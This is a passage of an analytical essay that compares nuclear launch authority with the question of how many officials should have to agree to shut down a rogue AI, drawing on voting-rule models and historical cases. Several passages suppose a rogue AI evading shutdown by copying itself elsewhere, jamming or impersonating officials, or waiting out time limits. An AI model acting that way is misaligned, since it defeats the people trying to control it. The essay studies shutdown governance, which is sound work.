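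Whitlark's main concern is deterrence, which means persuading an enemy that attacking would do it more harm than good. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president needs them and never go off by accident or without permission, which scholars call the "always/never dilemma". Whitlark fears that a new approval requirement would make it less certain that the president could use the weapons when needed. If an enemy thought that American leaders might still be arguing when its missiles arrived, it might decide to strike first. Allies that rely on American protection might also lose confidence and build their own nuclear weapons.

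Wellerstein agrees that speed matters for a country that could lose its weapons in a surprise attack, and that an enemy might try to exploit a complicated procedure by killing someone whose consent it requires. But every nuclear state already accepts some complication, such as codes and two-person rules, to prevent unauthorised use. A system could also return automatically to sole authority under preset conditions, for instance if the other officials were dead or out of reach, so that an enemy would gain nothing by killing them.

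Whitlark's objection is also much stronger against a vote in Congress than against a phone call to one more official. She accepts that the call would be quicker, but she thinks even a short delay would be unwise.

A third reason for leaving the decision to one person is clear responsibility. A committee might dither or let each member shift responsibility to the others. Wellerstein compares this to Plato's argument that a ship needs a single captain, and notes that Plato used it to defend dictatorship. But governments make many grave decisions in groups. Wellerstein does think the size of the group matters, and cites a colleague's summary of the sociologist Georg Simmel's 1908 work, which says that two people can get things done but a third starts to get in the way.

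Other countries seem to require more than one person to authorise a strike. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a briefcase for authorising one, and Wellerstein believes at least two of them must do so. Israel apparently requires the prime minister and the defence minister to agree, and brings in another minister when one person holds both jobs. In France, the president has half of the codes and a senior military aide has the other half. China requires the heads of two committees, but the same man leads both, so he can meet the requirement alone.

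Secrecy makes all of this uncertain, and Singh describes France as highly centralised. But if the Russian account is right, it weakens the argument from speed, because Russia also has to plan for missiles that arrive within half an hour.

A simpler defence is that no president since 1945 has used a nuclear weapon. Singh gives this record some weight, and adds that the fear of public anger or impeachment might restrain a president. But he also cites a survey by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino which suggests that a president might expect the public to forgive a nuclear attack. Most Americans were willing to support one that would kill 100,000 civilians in a city if the alternative was losing many American soldiers in a hypothetical war with Iran.

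Whitlark thinks the present system could be improved. She would teach new presidents far more about nuclear weapons and have them rehearse the decisions they might face. She also wants defence and legal officials to discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime. These measures are sensible and wouldn't slow anything down. But a president could ignore all that training in a real crisis, and Whitlark expects politicians to avoid rehearsals in case a poor performance leaks.

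### Who wakes whom

At the 2017 Senate hearing, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished between cases where the military wakes the president because sensors suggest that an attack is coming and cases where the president wakes the military because he or she wants to start one. This distinction has shaped much of the debate since.

Most reformers would restrict only the first use of nuclear weapons and leave retaliation alone. Jonas and McWhorter (2021), in *Nuclear Launch Authority*, draw the line there because a decision to retaliate may have to be made within minutes. If a second official had to agree and could not be reached, the country could lose its chance to respond. Even most critics of sole authority accept that the Constitution lets a president answer an attack without asking Congress. When a president wants to strike first, there is usually time to ask somebody else,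 and this is also when a reckless or unstable president would be most dangerous.

It is not always clear what counts as retaliation. In their law-journal article on the same proposal, Jonas and McWhorter include responses to chemical or biological attacks, and to conventional attacks large enough to threaten the country's existence. Wellerstein asks whether a terrorist's nuclear bomb, or a single missile that failed in mid-air, should free the president from every check.

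Feaver's two situations also don't exactly match first use and retaliation. Blair reports that Strategic Command now starts the emergency procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, and sometimes before a foreign missile has left the ground. The military would then have woken the president, but an American launch would still be the first use of nuclear weapons. Time would be short, and the president would be acting on a guess about what the other side would do.

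Restricting first use also does nothing about false missile warnings, because almost all of these proposals would still authorize a president to retaliate against an attack that wasn't happening.

### Whose agreement the president would need

The main proposals differ over who should hold the veto and when it should apply. Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would give it to Congress. Moniz and Nunn would too, but with a larger exception. Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would prefer to give it to cabinet members.

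| Proposal | Whose agreement the president would need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu | Congress, in a declaration of war that expressly authorises a nuclear strike | First use |
| Moniz and Nunn | Congress, by statute or when it authorises the use of force | First use, unless an attack on the US or an ally has begun or is imminent |
| Betts and Waxman | The Defense Secretary, to certify that the order is genuine, and the Attorney General, to certify that it is legal | First use |
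| Singh | The same two officials, with no role for Congress | First use |
| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | Whoever is first and second in line to succeed the president, usually the vice president and the House Speaker | Any use, if they can be reached |
| Jonas and McWhorter | The vice president and the Defense Secretary | First use |

### A vote in Congress

Involving Congress has the clearest democratic appeal, because its members are elected and the Constitution gives them the power to declare war. The idea dates back to at least 1972, when the Senate voted 68 to 10 against an amendment by William Fulbright that would have required congressional approval for first use of nuclear weapons. Three years later, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested letting a committee of congressional leaders approve a strike by majority vote.

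Blair worries that Markey and Lieu's bill would keep the president from acting if, say, North Korea were about to launch. Getting congressional approval could take too long even with more warning. And once Congress had authorised a strike, the president could still make a terrible decision alone later in the same crisis. Singh adds that an enemy might see the House vote for nuclear war and the Senate vote against it.

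Wellerstein suspects that the bill's supporters don't expect Congress ever to approve first use. If he is right, the bill amounts to a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and complaints about slow voting are irrelevant. The real disagreement is then over whether the United States should be able to threaten first use.

Singh thinks it should, and cites the 1991 Gulf War, when Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. American leaders had already ruled this out in private, so Baker was bluffing, and historians disagree about whether the bluff worked. Under the bill, he could not have made the threat credibly unless Congress had openly authorised it beforehand. Joe Biden took the opposite view as outgoing vice president in January 2017, saying it was hard to imagine a plausible case in which the United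 States would need to use nuclear weapons first.

The bill would not weaken the threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack, so Whitlark's warning that an enemy could strike during a debate in Congress applies mainly to other kinds of attack. Those are still a serious concern for allies such as South Korea that face large conventional armies. But Congress may do little to restrain a president. Wellerstein notes that it has often been happy to let presidents go to war, and that some members are more warlike than the president.

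Moniz and Nunn's exception for an imminent attack would deal with Blair's North Korean example. The exception's weakness is that the president would probably decide what "imminent" meant. Blair had the impression that the generals would largely defer to the president on that question too. Moniz and Nunn also want a permanent council of congressional leaders who would consult the president regularly, so that the two sides would already trust each other before a crisis.

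The law is unsettled on whether Congress may restrict a president in this way. Singh accepts that Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, but doubts that it can tell a commander in chief how to use weapons the country already has. Other constitutional scholars think Congress has complete power over the armed forces. The courts have usually avoided such disputes.

### Certification by the cabinet

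Betts and Waxman's proposal would require less of the officials involved. The Defense Secretary would confirm only that the order came from the president, and the Attorney General only that it was legal. Either could send a deputy. Blair values the Defense Secretary's confirmation as a defence against hackers who might forge an order.

Neither official would have to think the attack wise, and Singh accepts that both might approve an order they considered a mistake. Wellerstein is not reassured by the idea of lawyers arguing over technicalities, because the law of armed conflict leaves so much room for interpretation. Blair says the government would have to settle firm guidelines in advance for the legal check to be more than a rubber stamp. Jonas and McWhorter object that the Attorney General is not regularly involved in military affairs.

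Gronlund and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A president could keep dismissing cabinet members and their replacements until one agreed. Something like this happened in October 1973, when Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy refused and resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order.

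Singh knows this history and still supports the proposal. Nixon got his way that night, but the resignations damaged his presidency beyond repair. A president who had to fire the Defense Secretary and the Attorney General before starting a nuclear war would face the same kind of crisis, and Singh hopes this would deter all but the most determined presidents. He prefers the proposal to a vote in Congress because it keeps deliberations secret and adds only a short delay. That delay would matter mainly if an enemy attack were imminent.

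He acknowledges that a president could fill both posts with friends or relatives, so the Senate would have to examine nominees much more carefully. If the rule came from an executive order, the president could cancel it. A law would be harder to escape, but a president who considered it unconstitutional might ignore it.

### People the president cannot fire

Gronlund and colleagues choose the vice president and the Speaker of the House, whom the president cannot dismiss. Both are elected, and the law already makes them next in line to take over the nuclear arsenal. They would decide whether the president was mentally fit to give the order and whether the attack was lawful, and either could refuse. They would not have to approve the details of the attack plan.

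This is also the only proposal in the table that covers retaliation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession so that the war room can find a successor if the president dies. The same system could connect the two officials to a launch decision. If the war room could reach only one of them, that person's agreement would be enough, and if it could reach neither, the president would decide alone.

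The fallback is a good answer to the fear of a surprise attack. It is harder to believe that three people could make a considered decision together when an attack seemed to be under way. Gronlund and colleagues say that officials would have less than 10 minutes and that this should be enough. Blair's evidence that senior advisers often miss the emergency call suggests otherwise, although a launch did not require those advisers' agreement.

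Jonas and McWhorter object to requiring the Speaker's approval, because the Speaker often belongs to the party opposing the president. They ask whether anyone can imagine Donald Trump seeking Nancy Pelosi's approval for a nuclear strike, and they fear that the parties would bargain over it. Some people might reply that a president who could not persuade a single opponent should not start a nuclear war. Jonas and McWhorter also argue that giving a member of Congress a veto over a military operation would breach the separation of powers.

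Jonas and McWhorter would replace the Speaker with the Defense Secretary, who should understand what the weapons would do and would have to obtain legal advice and share it with the other two. The vice president would provide independence, as the only other official elected by the whole country. If time were short and neither could be reached, the deputy defense secretary and the Secretary of State would stand in. The president could still fire the Defense Secretary but not the vice president, so this plan is harder for a president to defeat than Betts and Waxman's. However, a vice president who owes the job to the president may be reluctant to refuse. Jonas and McWhorter would start with a law passed by both parties and eventually amend the Constitution.

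### More time to decide

All these proposals accept that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack, but Blair wants to change that. The United States keeps its silo-based missiles ready to launch on warning, which means after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads can destroy them. In some situations, the head of Strategic Command may have 30 seconds to brief the president, who then has six minutes or less to decide. Officers call this "jamming" the president, because the procedure pushes the president towards approving a launch quickly.

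Blair would end launch on warning and retire the silo-based missiles. Submarines carry most of the country's nuclear warheads and are hard for an enemy to find at sea. They could wait months for an order, so the president could find out whether an attack was real, who was responsible and what remained of the government before responding.

This would remove the most persuasive reason for sole authority. A president with a day to decide on retaliation would have time to obtain one or two other signatures, even after an attack. Whitlark's concern about credible deterrence would also be easier to meet, because an enemy could not escape retaliation by striking quickly. The change would not stop a president who wanted to start a nuclear war, so Blair also supports a law against first use.

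The plan depends on someone with authority surviving the attack. Blair admits that the command system is vulnerable and says that protecting it should come before buying new weapons. Presidents would have to leave for a safe command post rather than stay on the phone and decide. Congress is also an obstacle. In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, Garamendi, a California Democrat in the House, notes that Congress has repeatedly required the country to keep at least 400 land-based missiles. He thinks his colleagues defer too much to the military on nuclear strategy.

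There is more agreement on reducing the pressure to decide quickly than on who should hold a veto. Gronlund and colleagues would also end launch on warning, and Singh, who is wary of restricting the president, would get rid of the silo-based missiles too. Moniz and Nunn want the United States and Russia to give their leaders more time. In 2019, they argued that Russia's large force of missiles on high alert was the only real reason for such haste, because a war with China or North Korea would not require a decision within minutes.

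### The bills of 2025 and the Iran war

Markey and Lieu first introduced their bill during the Obama administration. The 2017 version had 81 co-sponsors in the House, only one of them a Republican, and never came to a vote. Markey reintroduced it in the Senate on 22 January 2025 as the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, with six co-sponsors, and a House version followed the next day. By June 2026, neither bill had moved since going to committee, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

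The new version would ban federal spending on a first strike that Congress had not authorised. Its official summary defines a first strike as one made without confirming that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. Read strictly, this might forbid launch on warning, which means firing back while enemy missiles are in the air but before any has landed. Whitlark described the 2019 version as requiring only that an enemy had launched an attack, which would allow launch on warning. Congress would need to clarify the definition, because it could determine whether a president may respond during those six minutes.

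The war with Iran has made the argument urgent again. In May, Slovic and McDermott warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that President Trump has many of the psychological traits that could lead to an indefensible nuclear attack. In late October, the campaign group Back from the Brink accused him of repeatedly threatening to use nuclear weapons against Iran after the midterm elections. More than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent such an attack (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026). Markey and Lieu's bill and the AI Kill Switch Act will both lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed them.

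## How many people should have to agree to a shutdown

Most arguments for restraining a president's power to launch a nuclear first strike assume that the order is dangerous and refusing it is safe. Refusing to shut down a rogue AI, however, may allow it to spread. The arguments therefore apply much better to shutdowns that are dangerous to carry out and safe to refuse than to others.

### Which shutdowns resemble a launch

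The electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer discusses would require a nuclear launch, so under current practice the US president could order it alone, whatever its purpose. Most of the proposed limits on first use of nuclear weapons would presumably apply to it too. Shutting down a national power grid involves no weapons, but a mistaken shutdown, like a mistaken launch, would kill people before anyone could reverse it.

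The comparison mostly fails for shutting down one model or one data centre. A mistaken order interrupts a service for some hours until the operator switches it back on, whereas a mistaken veto may let the AI copy itself to places where nobody can find it. Requiring three signatures to pause a test would guard against the smaller harm but make the larger one more likely. A network shutdown falls in between, since engineers can restore the settings within days but hospitals and banks would suffer in the meantime.

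Most critics of sole authority would still let a president answer a nuclear attack alone, because there may be only minutes to respond. A rogue AI emergency looks more like an incoming attack than a first strike, since subordinates raise the alarm and the leader has to react. But the most drastic measures often take effect slowly. An attack on the domain name system would take about a day to work, so spending half an hour finding a second official would add little delay. The need for speed is therefore a better reason to let one person stop a model than to let one person shut down the internet.

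Defenders of sole authority worry that an enemy could block a nuclear launch by killing someone whose consent is required. A rogue AI might block a shutdown without violence, by jamming an official's phone or impersonating a colleague, and each additional person who has to agree gives it another target.

Gruetzemacher borrows his escalating steps from nuclear strategy, where increasingly severe responses signal resolve to an enemy. He notes that against an AI the steps serve more to keep the response proportionate, and that the most severe step would need the highest level of political authorisation. That requirement specifies how senior the decision-maker should be, but not how many people should have to agree.

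### How likely the emergency has to be

The earlier test weighed the cost of a measure, *C*, against the chance of a real emergency, *p*, the chance that the measure works, now *e*, and the loss it would avert, now *L*. On expected cost alone, a shutdown is worth ordering when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI would cause a loss of $10 trillion and the shutdown would cost $100 billion. If the shutdown is certain to work, it is worth ordering when the chance of a real emergency is above 1 per cent. If it works only one time in five, the chance must be above 5 per cent.

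The example shows that officials could be right to order a very expensive shutdown even if they believe the alarm is probably false. At a 5 per cent threshold, up to 19 in 20 such orders would be needless. Officials therefore shouldn't vote no just because the alarm is probably false. Whoever calls the vote should ask them whether the danger is likely enough to justify this particular measure.

### Voting rules for three officials

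Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where managers sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, in which every level must approve a project, with "polyarchies", in which any one unit can approve it. A hierarchy approves fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, in which a set number of members must agree. The same mathematics applies to a decision about whether to order a shutdown.

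Suppose three officials judge a warning independently, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whether the emergency is real or not. If all three must agree, they approve a needed shutdown in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 per cent of cases and miss the other 27.1 per cent. They approve a needless shutdown only when all three are wrong, in 0.1 per cent of false alarms. If any one of them can give the order, they miss 0.1 per cent of real emergencies and act on 27.1 per cent of false alarms.

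A rule of two out of three fails when exactly two officials are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent.

This applies to both kinds of error, so two out of three does better on both counts than one official deciding alone.

It is not always the best rule, however. Sah and Stiglitz's result depends on a ratio, β, which here compares the expected cost of needless shutdowns with the expected net gain from needed ones:

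β = (1 − *p*)*C* / [*p*(*eL* − *C*)].

In this formula, *p* is the chance of a real emergency before the officials give their opinions. β is below 1 exactly when *p* × *e* × *L* exceeds *C*. If officials are equally prone to both errors, the best rule never requires more than a majority when β is below 1 and never requires less than a majority when β is above 1.

For three officials with a 10 per cent error rate, requiring two to agree is best whenever β is between 1/9 and 9. In the $10 trillion example, with a shutdown that always works, this range corresponds to *p* from about 0.1 to 8 per cent. Below this range all three should have to agree, and above it any one of them should be able to give the order. If the shutdown works only one time in five, the range is about 0.6 to 32 per cent.

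A more destructive measure should require more officials to agree. Suppose a blackout would cost $1 trillion and had an even chance of preventing the same $10 trillion loss. Requiring unanimity would be best if *p* were below about 3 per cent, and letting any one official act would be best only if it were above 69 per cent. Nobody could apply these cut-offs precisely, because there is no record of how often warnings of a rogue AI turn out to be real. But requiring two out of three officials to agree is a reasonable choice when they cannot estimate *p* closely.

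The model assumes that all the officials want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. A real official might want to punish a company or cut off critics before an election. If any one of three people could give the order, the least trustworthy could give it alone, which is a good reason to require agreement for measures that are open to abuse. Sah and Stiglitz also acknowledge that people may adjust their own judgements to offset others' errors. An official who knows that two others must agree might approve a weak case and leave them to check it.

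### When everyone hears the same briefing

The 2.8 per cent figure depends on the officials making separate mistakes. In practice, the same specialists would probably brief all three, and a false or incomplete briefing could mislead them together. If this happened in one case in twenty, the two-out-of-three rule would go wrong in

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7 per cent of cases.

| Rule | Real emergencies missed, separate errors | False alarms acted on, separate errors | Real emergencies missed, shared briefing | False alarms acted on, shared briefing |
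|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 10% | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| All three agree | 27.1% | 0.1% | 30.7% | 5.1% |
| Two of three agree | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 30.7% |

Requiring unanimity loses most of its appeal when the three officials rely on the same briefing. They would act on about one false alarm in twenty, compared with one in a thousand if their errors were independent, and they would still miss almost a third of real emergencies.

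Adding more officials would not solve this. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. That chance is 95 per cent in this example, so a hundred officials would still be wrong about one time in twenty. If better evidence cut the share of misleading briefings to one in a hundred, three officials would be wrong 3.8 per cent of the time. A second, independent source of evidence would reduce errors more than a fourth official would.

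Dietrich and List also found that even an enormous jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This is a problem for Gruetzemacher's requirement of extremely high confidence before the most severe shutdowns, because a panel of any size may be unable to reach that confidence if all its members depend on the same doubtful evidence.

### Delay and absence

Officials who consider a shutdown at the same time can decide faster than officials who pass it up a chain, as Sah and Stiglitz point out. But they also need time to talk. If each of *n* people takes *r* minutes to explain what they know, a shared call takes *nr* minutes and a series of one-to-one calls takes *nr*(*n* − 1). Three officials who need five minutes each would take 15 minutes on a shared call or 30 on separate ones. Seven officials would take 35 minutes on a shared call or three and a half hours on separate ones.

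A half-hour delay might not have mattered much in July, when OpenAI took hours to begin stopping its runs, but it could matter a great deal if a model were copying itself out of its only data centre.

Officials may also be asleep, on a plane or cut off by the emergency itself. Suppose each of the three has a one in ten chance of being out of reach, and assume again that their errors are independent. A missing official counts as a refusal, so a rule requiring all three to agree would now miss 46.9 per cent of real emergencies. Requiring two of the three would miss 9.5 per cent, and letting any one act would miss 0.7 per cent.

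Requiring two out of three officials to agree is also the best protection against one who is ill, drunk or being blackmailed. That official could block a shutdown if all three had to agree, or order one if any of them could act alone. Under a two-out-of-three rule, he or she would need another official's support to do either.

Deputies would help when officials can't be reached, provided they did not all depend on the same phone network. The system could also let one person decide when the others are out of reach, as Wellerstein suggests for nuclear weapons. But an attacker who wanted a needless shutdown would then have a reason to isolate one official and send that person a forged alarm. This fallback is therefore safer for pausing a model than for cutting off a region's electricity. China's leader holds more than one of the posts in its nuclear system, and the rules for AI shutdowns should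 prevent anyone from doing the same.

### Who answers for a missed emergency

Wellerstein says that small groups are more prone to groupthink, while in large ones everyone may give up responsibility. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines responsibility precisely enough to show how a voting rule can leave nobody responsible. Under this definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if they could at some point have guaranteed the opposite one.

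Their example is the launch of a Minuteman missile, which requires an order from the president and two officers turning their keys at the same time. If the missile is launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and the president orders nothing, nobody is responsible for the failure to respond. The president could not have guaranteed a launch, because either officer might have refused to turn a key.

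If three officials had to sign a shutdown order, each would be held responsible for approving an unnecessary shutdown but not for failing to act in a real emergency, so cautious officials would have a reason to refuse. In a secret majority vote, no single official could be held responsible for either mistake.

Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see the choices already made, a procedure has no such gaps only if, however events unfold, there is a point at which one person can settle the matter either way. Their definition is narrow, and most people would blame a president who ignored a real attack. But the result supports naming one duty official to decide on a quick stop, even if several people have the technical means. So does the escalator case near Boston, where nobody pressed the button although anyone could have.

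### Comparing the candidates

Each likely decision-maker has some of the qualities the job requires.

| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Fast once staff have reached and briefed him or her | Depends on advisers | Strong, to voters and Congress | May favour or punish a company, or fear blame before an election |
| Cabinet secretary | Fast if the secretary or a deputy is on call | Depends on the department's staff | Fairly strong, to the president and Congress | May protect the department's own programmes |
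| Expert agency | Fast only with specialists on duty day and night | Strong on technical evidence, weaker on wider effects | Weaker, because voters cannot remove its staff | May depend on developers for data and recruits |
| Developer | Fastest for models on its own machines | Best on the model, but may not notice an escape | Mainly to owners, customers and courts | Loses money and ground to competitors by stopping |
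| Grid or cloud operator | Fast for its own equipment | Good on the equipment, poor on the AI | Mainly to regulators and customers | Loses business and may face lawsuits |
| Panel | Slowest | Broadest, if members have separate sources | Weak, because members can blame one another | Members' interests may offset one another |

The developer is the obvious party to stop its own model, but its conflict of interest makes it a poor choice for the final say. Stopping costs the company money, so a decision to stop is a strong sign that its staff are worried, while a decision to keep running is a much weaker sign that the model is safe. The law could let a developer stop its model at any time, but let somebody else overrule a refusal to stop and approve the restart after a serious incident. The same reasoning applies to a cloud company, although it would need outside advice to know which customer's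 machines to stop.

A president is best suited to decide on measures that would affect the whole country, because the choice involves much more than technical facts. Expert staff could handle most small cases if the law gave them the authority to act and people on night duty.

The American government already has a model for the panel in the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND that simulated this committee. Participants had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack launched by rogue AI agents. Such a committee could bring together officials from defence, intelligence and economic departments. But the Principals Committee only advises, so giving its members a vote would be a much larger change than asking for their opinion.

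A smaller change would be to amend the AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, to require any two of three officials to agree to a shutdown. The bill currently has the Homeland Security Secretary decide after consulting the other two. The change would keep the number of people small and let them act without one member. But the president can fire all three, so the rule would protect against one official's mistake better than against pressure from the White House.

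### One person to stop, more people to continue

The number of people who must agree can also depend on how long the shutdown lasts. One person could order a short stop, and more people would have to agree to extend it. This suits measures whose harm builds up gradually, because the first hours do comparatively little damage and investigators can use them to gather evidence.

Suppose the $100 billion shutdown lasts ten days and costs $10 billion a day. If it is certain to work, all ten days are justified only if the chance of a real emergency is above 1 per cent. A one-day stop that keeps the AI in place for investigators costs a tenth as much, so it is justified at a chance of about 0.1 per cent. A warning with a 0.5 per cent chance of being real would therefore justify the first day, but not all ten unless the investigation found something worrying.

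The person on duty at a developer could pause a model for a day, and a colleague outside the team running it would have to approve any extension. A named government official could shut down a data centre for a day, after which two out of three officials would have to agree to keep it shut down. For a network or a regional power supply, two out of three officials should have to agree before the shutdown starts and renew their decision every few hours. The effects of an electromagnetic pulse can't be limited to a short period, so any agreement would have to come before it is used. These time limits are only suggestions, but one person's authority should expire sooner where a mistake would do more harm.

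South Africa's constitution requires broader support for a national emergency the longer it lasts. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, according to the text published by Acts Online. The first extension needs a majority of members, and later ones need at least 60 per cent. Each extension can last no more than three months. An AI shutdown would need limits of hours or days, but a longer one would likewise need broader support.

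Gruetzemacher's warning against lifting containment too early is the most serious objection to automatic expiry. A hostile AI that knew the time limit could wait it out. But responders might never be sure that the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher says one method certain to work is leaving some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, and that replacing the affected computers and networks would give nearly complete confidence. He thinks people would be unlikely to accept this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence.

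The law could set a different default for each measure in case officials fail to vote on an extension in time. A suspended model should stay off, because keeping it off does little harm and restarting it could be dangerous. Electricity to homes and hospitals should come back on, because each extra hour without it may kill people. In both cases, the person who ordered the first stop should not vote on the extension or be able to order another stop on the same evidence. Otherwise one official could keep a system shut down indefinitely by renewing the order each day.

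The people deciding on an extension should also get their own briefing. Suppose the earlier error rates apply, one official orders the stop, and two out of three others must agree to extend it. If everyone relied on the same briefing, 5.3 per cent of false alarms would lead to an extended shutdown. With a separate briefing that was equally reliable but wrong in different cases, only 1.1 per cent would. But a second vote creates another chance to end a stop that was needed. With separate briefings, the officials would miss a real emergency or end the stop too early in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 14.5 per cent if the first official decided alone. The second vote would be worth that risk only if the first stop produced better evidence.

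## Acting before a leader can be reached

Standing authority is permission, given in advance, to act under stated conditions. For example, an engineer on the night shift may be allowed to stop a model without phoning anyone. An automatic trigger doesn't need even the engineer, because equipment measures something, such as the frequency of a power grid, and acts when the reading crosses a limit that people chose beforehand. In both cases, people decide before the emergency and have to guess what it will look like.

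A written permission should specify what must have happened, who may act, what they may do and when the permission ends. The person who holds it may still misread the situation, hesitate, or let it pass to someone unsuitable. An automatic trigger removes the risk of hesitation, but it can act on a faulty reading or miss a danger its designers didn't think to measure.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

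In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some senior officers permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. His administration feared a surprise Soviet attack more than a rogue general, as Wellerstein told Smithsonian Magazine.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces, with many deletions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instructions to Strategic Air Command. The instructions allowed certain commanders to defend the United States and its forces, or to retaliate against the country responsible for a nuclear attack, when there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide. Retaliation also required proof, through procedures the president had approved, that an attack had happened. The permission lapsed as soon as the commander could communicate with the president or a successor.

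The version in force in 1964 gave commanders more freedom where a mistake would kill fewer civilians. Bundy (1964) explained the rules to President Johnson in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Commanders could hit military targets in the air or at sea to stop an imminent attack if contacting the president would take too long. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack or answering a major assault on American forces abroad, they had to make every effort to reach him. After an assault abroad, they could strike the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union itself.

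Eisenhower worried that the permission would spread. He tightened the wording several times and said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Records published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that he also opposed letting these commanders pass the authority down without his approval, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe.

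The authority may have spread anyway. Daniel Ellsberg, a former government adviser who had toured military bases, told reporters in 1977 about a major he had met at Kunsan in South Korea. In 1960 the major had 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China (reported in *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’*). Ellsberg was recalling what the major believed, which does not prove that the major had permission. But even a mistaken belief could have led to an attack, because American nuclear weapons did not yet have coded locks.

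Secrecy made such problems harder to find. *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* recounts that Kennedy learned of the arrangement only after taking office, when a memo warned him that a subordinate commander "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". In 1964 Johnson told the public that he alone controlled nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him to correct the statement, but Johnson did not. The public learned of the instructions only in the early 1980s.

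The instructions also told commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one country had attacked, and even if the attack was accidental or used no nuclear weapons. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the October 1968 meeting at which Johnson's advisers unanimously asked him to change this. "This was dangerous," his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him. Johnson approved a more limited response the next day, more than four years after approving the earlier version.

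Governments could avoid some of this by making rules for AI emergencies expire every year unless officials renew them, which would force somebody to reread them. Governments could also publish who holds a permission and what it covers, while keeping the technical thresholds secret.

According to Blair (2014), Soviet leaders considered advance delegation unacceptable in a centralised political system, so they instead built a "dead hand" that automated retaliation. In other accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still have had to launch the missiles. Leaders who do not trust their subordinates can end up relying on a machine, and AI companies that do not trust tired night staff may be tempted to do the same.

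### Landing planes and shooting them down

On 11 September 2001, American officials gave two drastic orders about aircraft within half an hour. One worked almost perfectly and the other failed.

On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was running the national command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. When the centre learned at 9:42 am that a plane had hit the Pentagon, he ordered controllers to land every aircraft at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order, but about 4,500 planes landed without an accident, according to *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. Sliney did not need to know which planes had been hijacked, landing was routine for pilots and controllers, and the planes could take off again if he was wrong.

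The same command centre had no such power over fighter jets. At 9:49 its staff asked FAA headquarters whether to request them, and the person who answered said everybody had just left the room.

On September 11, 2001, only the president or the Defense Secretary could authorise shooting down an airliner. Vice President Dick Cheney gave the order between 10:10 and 10:15, after an aide told him that a plane was 80 miles from Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*. Cheney said he had President Bush's approval. The plane had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. Fox News reported that Cheney later believed, wrongly, that fighters had shot down a couple of aircraft.

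His order stopped with the military commander for the north-eastern United States, who did not relay it to the pilots, according to a statement by Philip Zelikow, the Commission's director, reported by RFE/RL. The commander said he had not understood its implications, and the officers below him were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The fighters already circling Washington had orders only to identify aircraft, while others that later took off from a nearby base at the Secret Service's request had permission to fire. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about this second group.

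A standing permission to shoot could have saved time, and officers who had rehearsed it would have known what it meant. But later that morning Cheney approved an attack on another aircraft approaching Washington, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. A pilot with clear permission to fire might have shot it down.

### The power cut nobody ordered and the oil nobody stopped

Electricity grid operators already have the kind of standing authority an AI emergency might need. When demand threatens to overload the grid, they may disconnect some customers (load shedding) without asking their managers, to prevent a much larger blackout.

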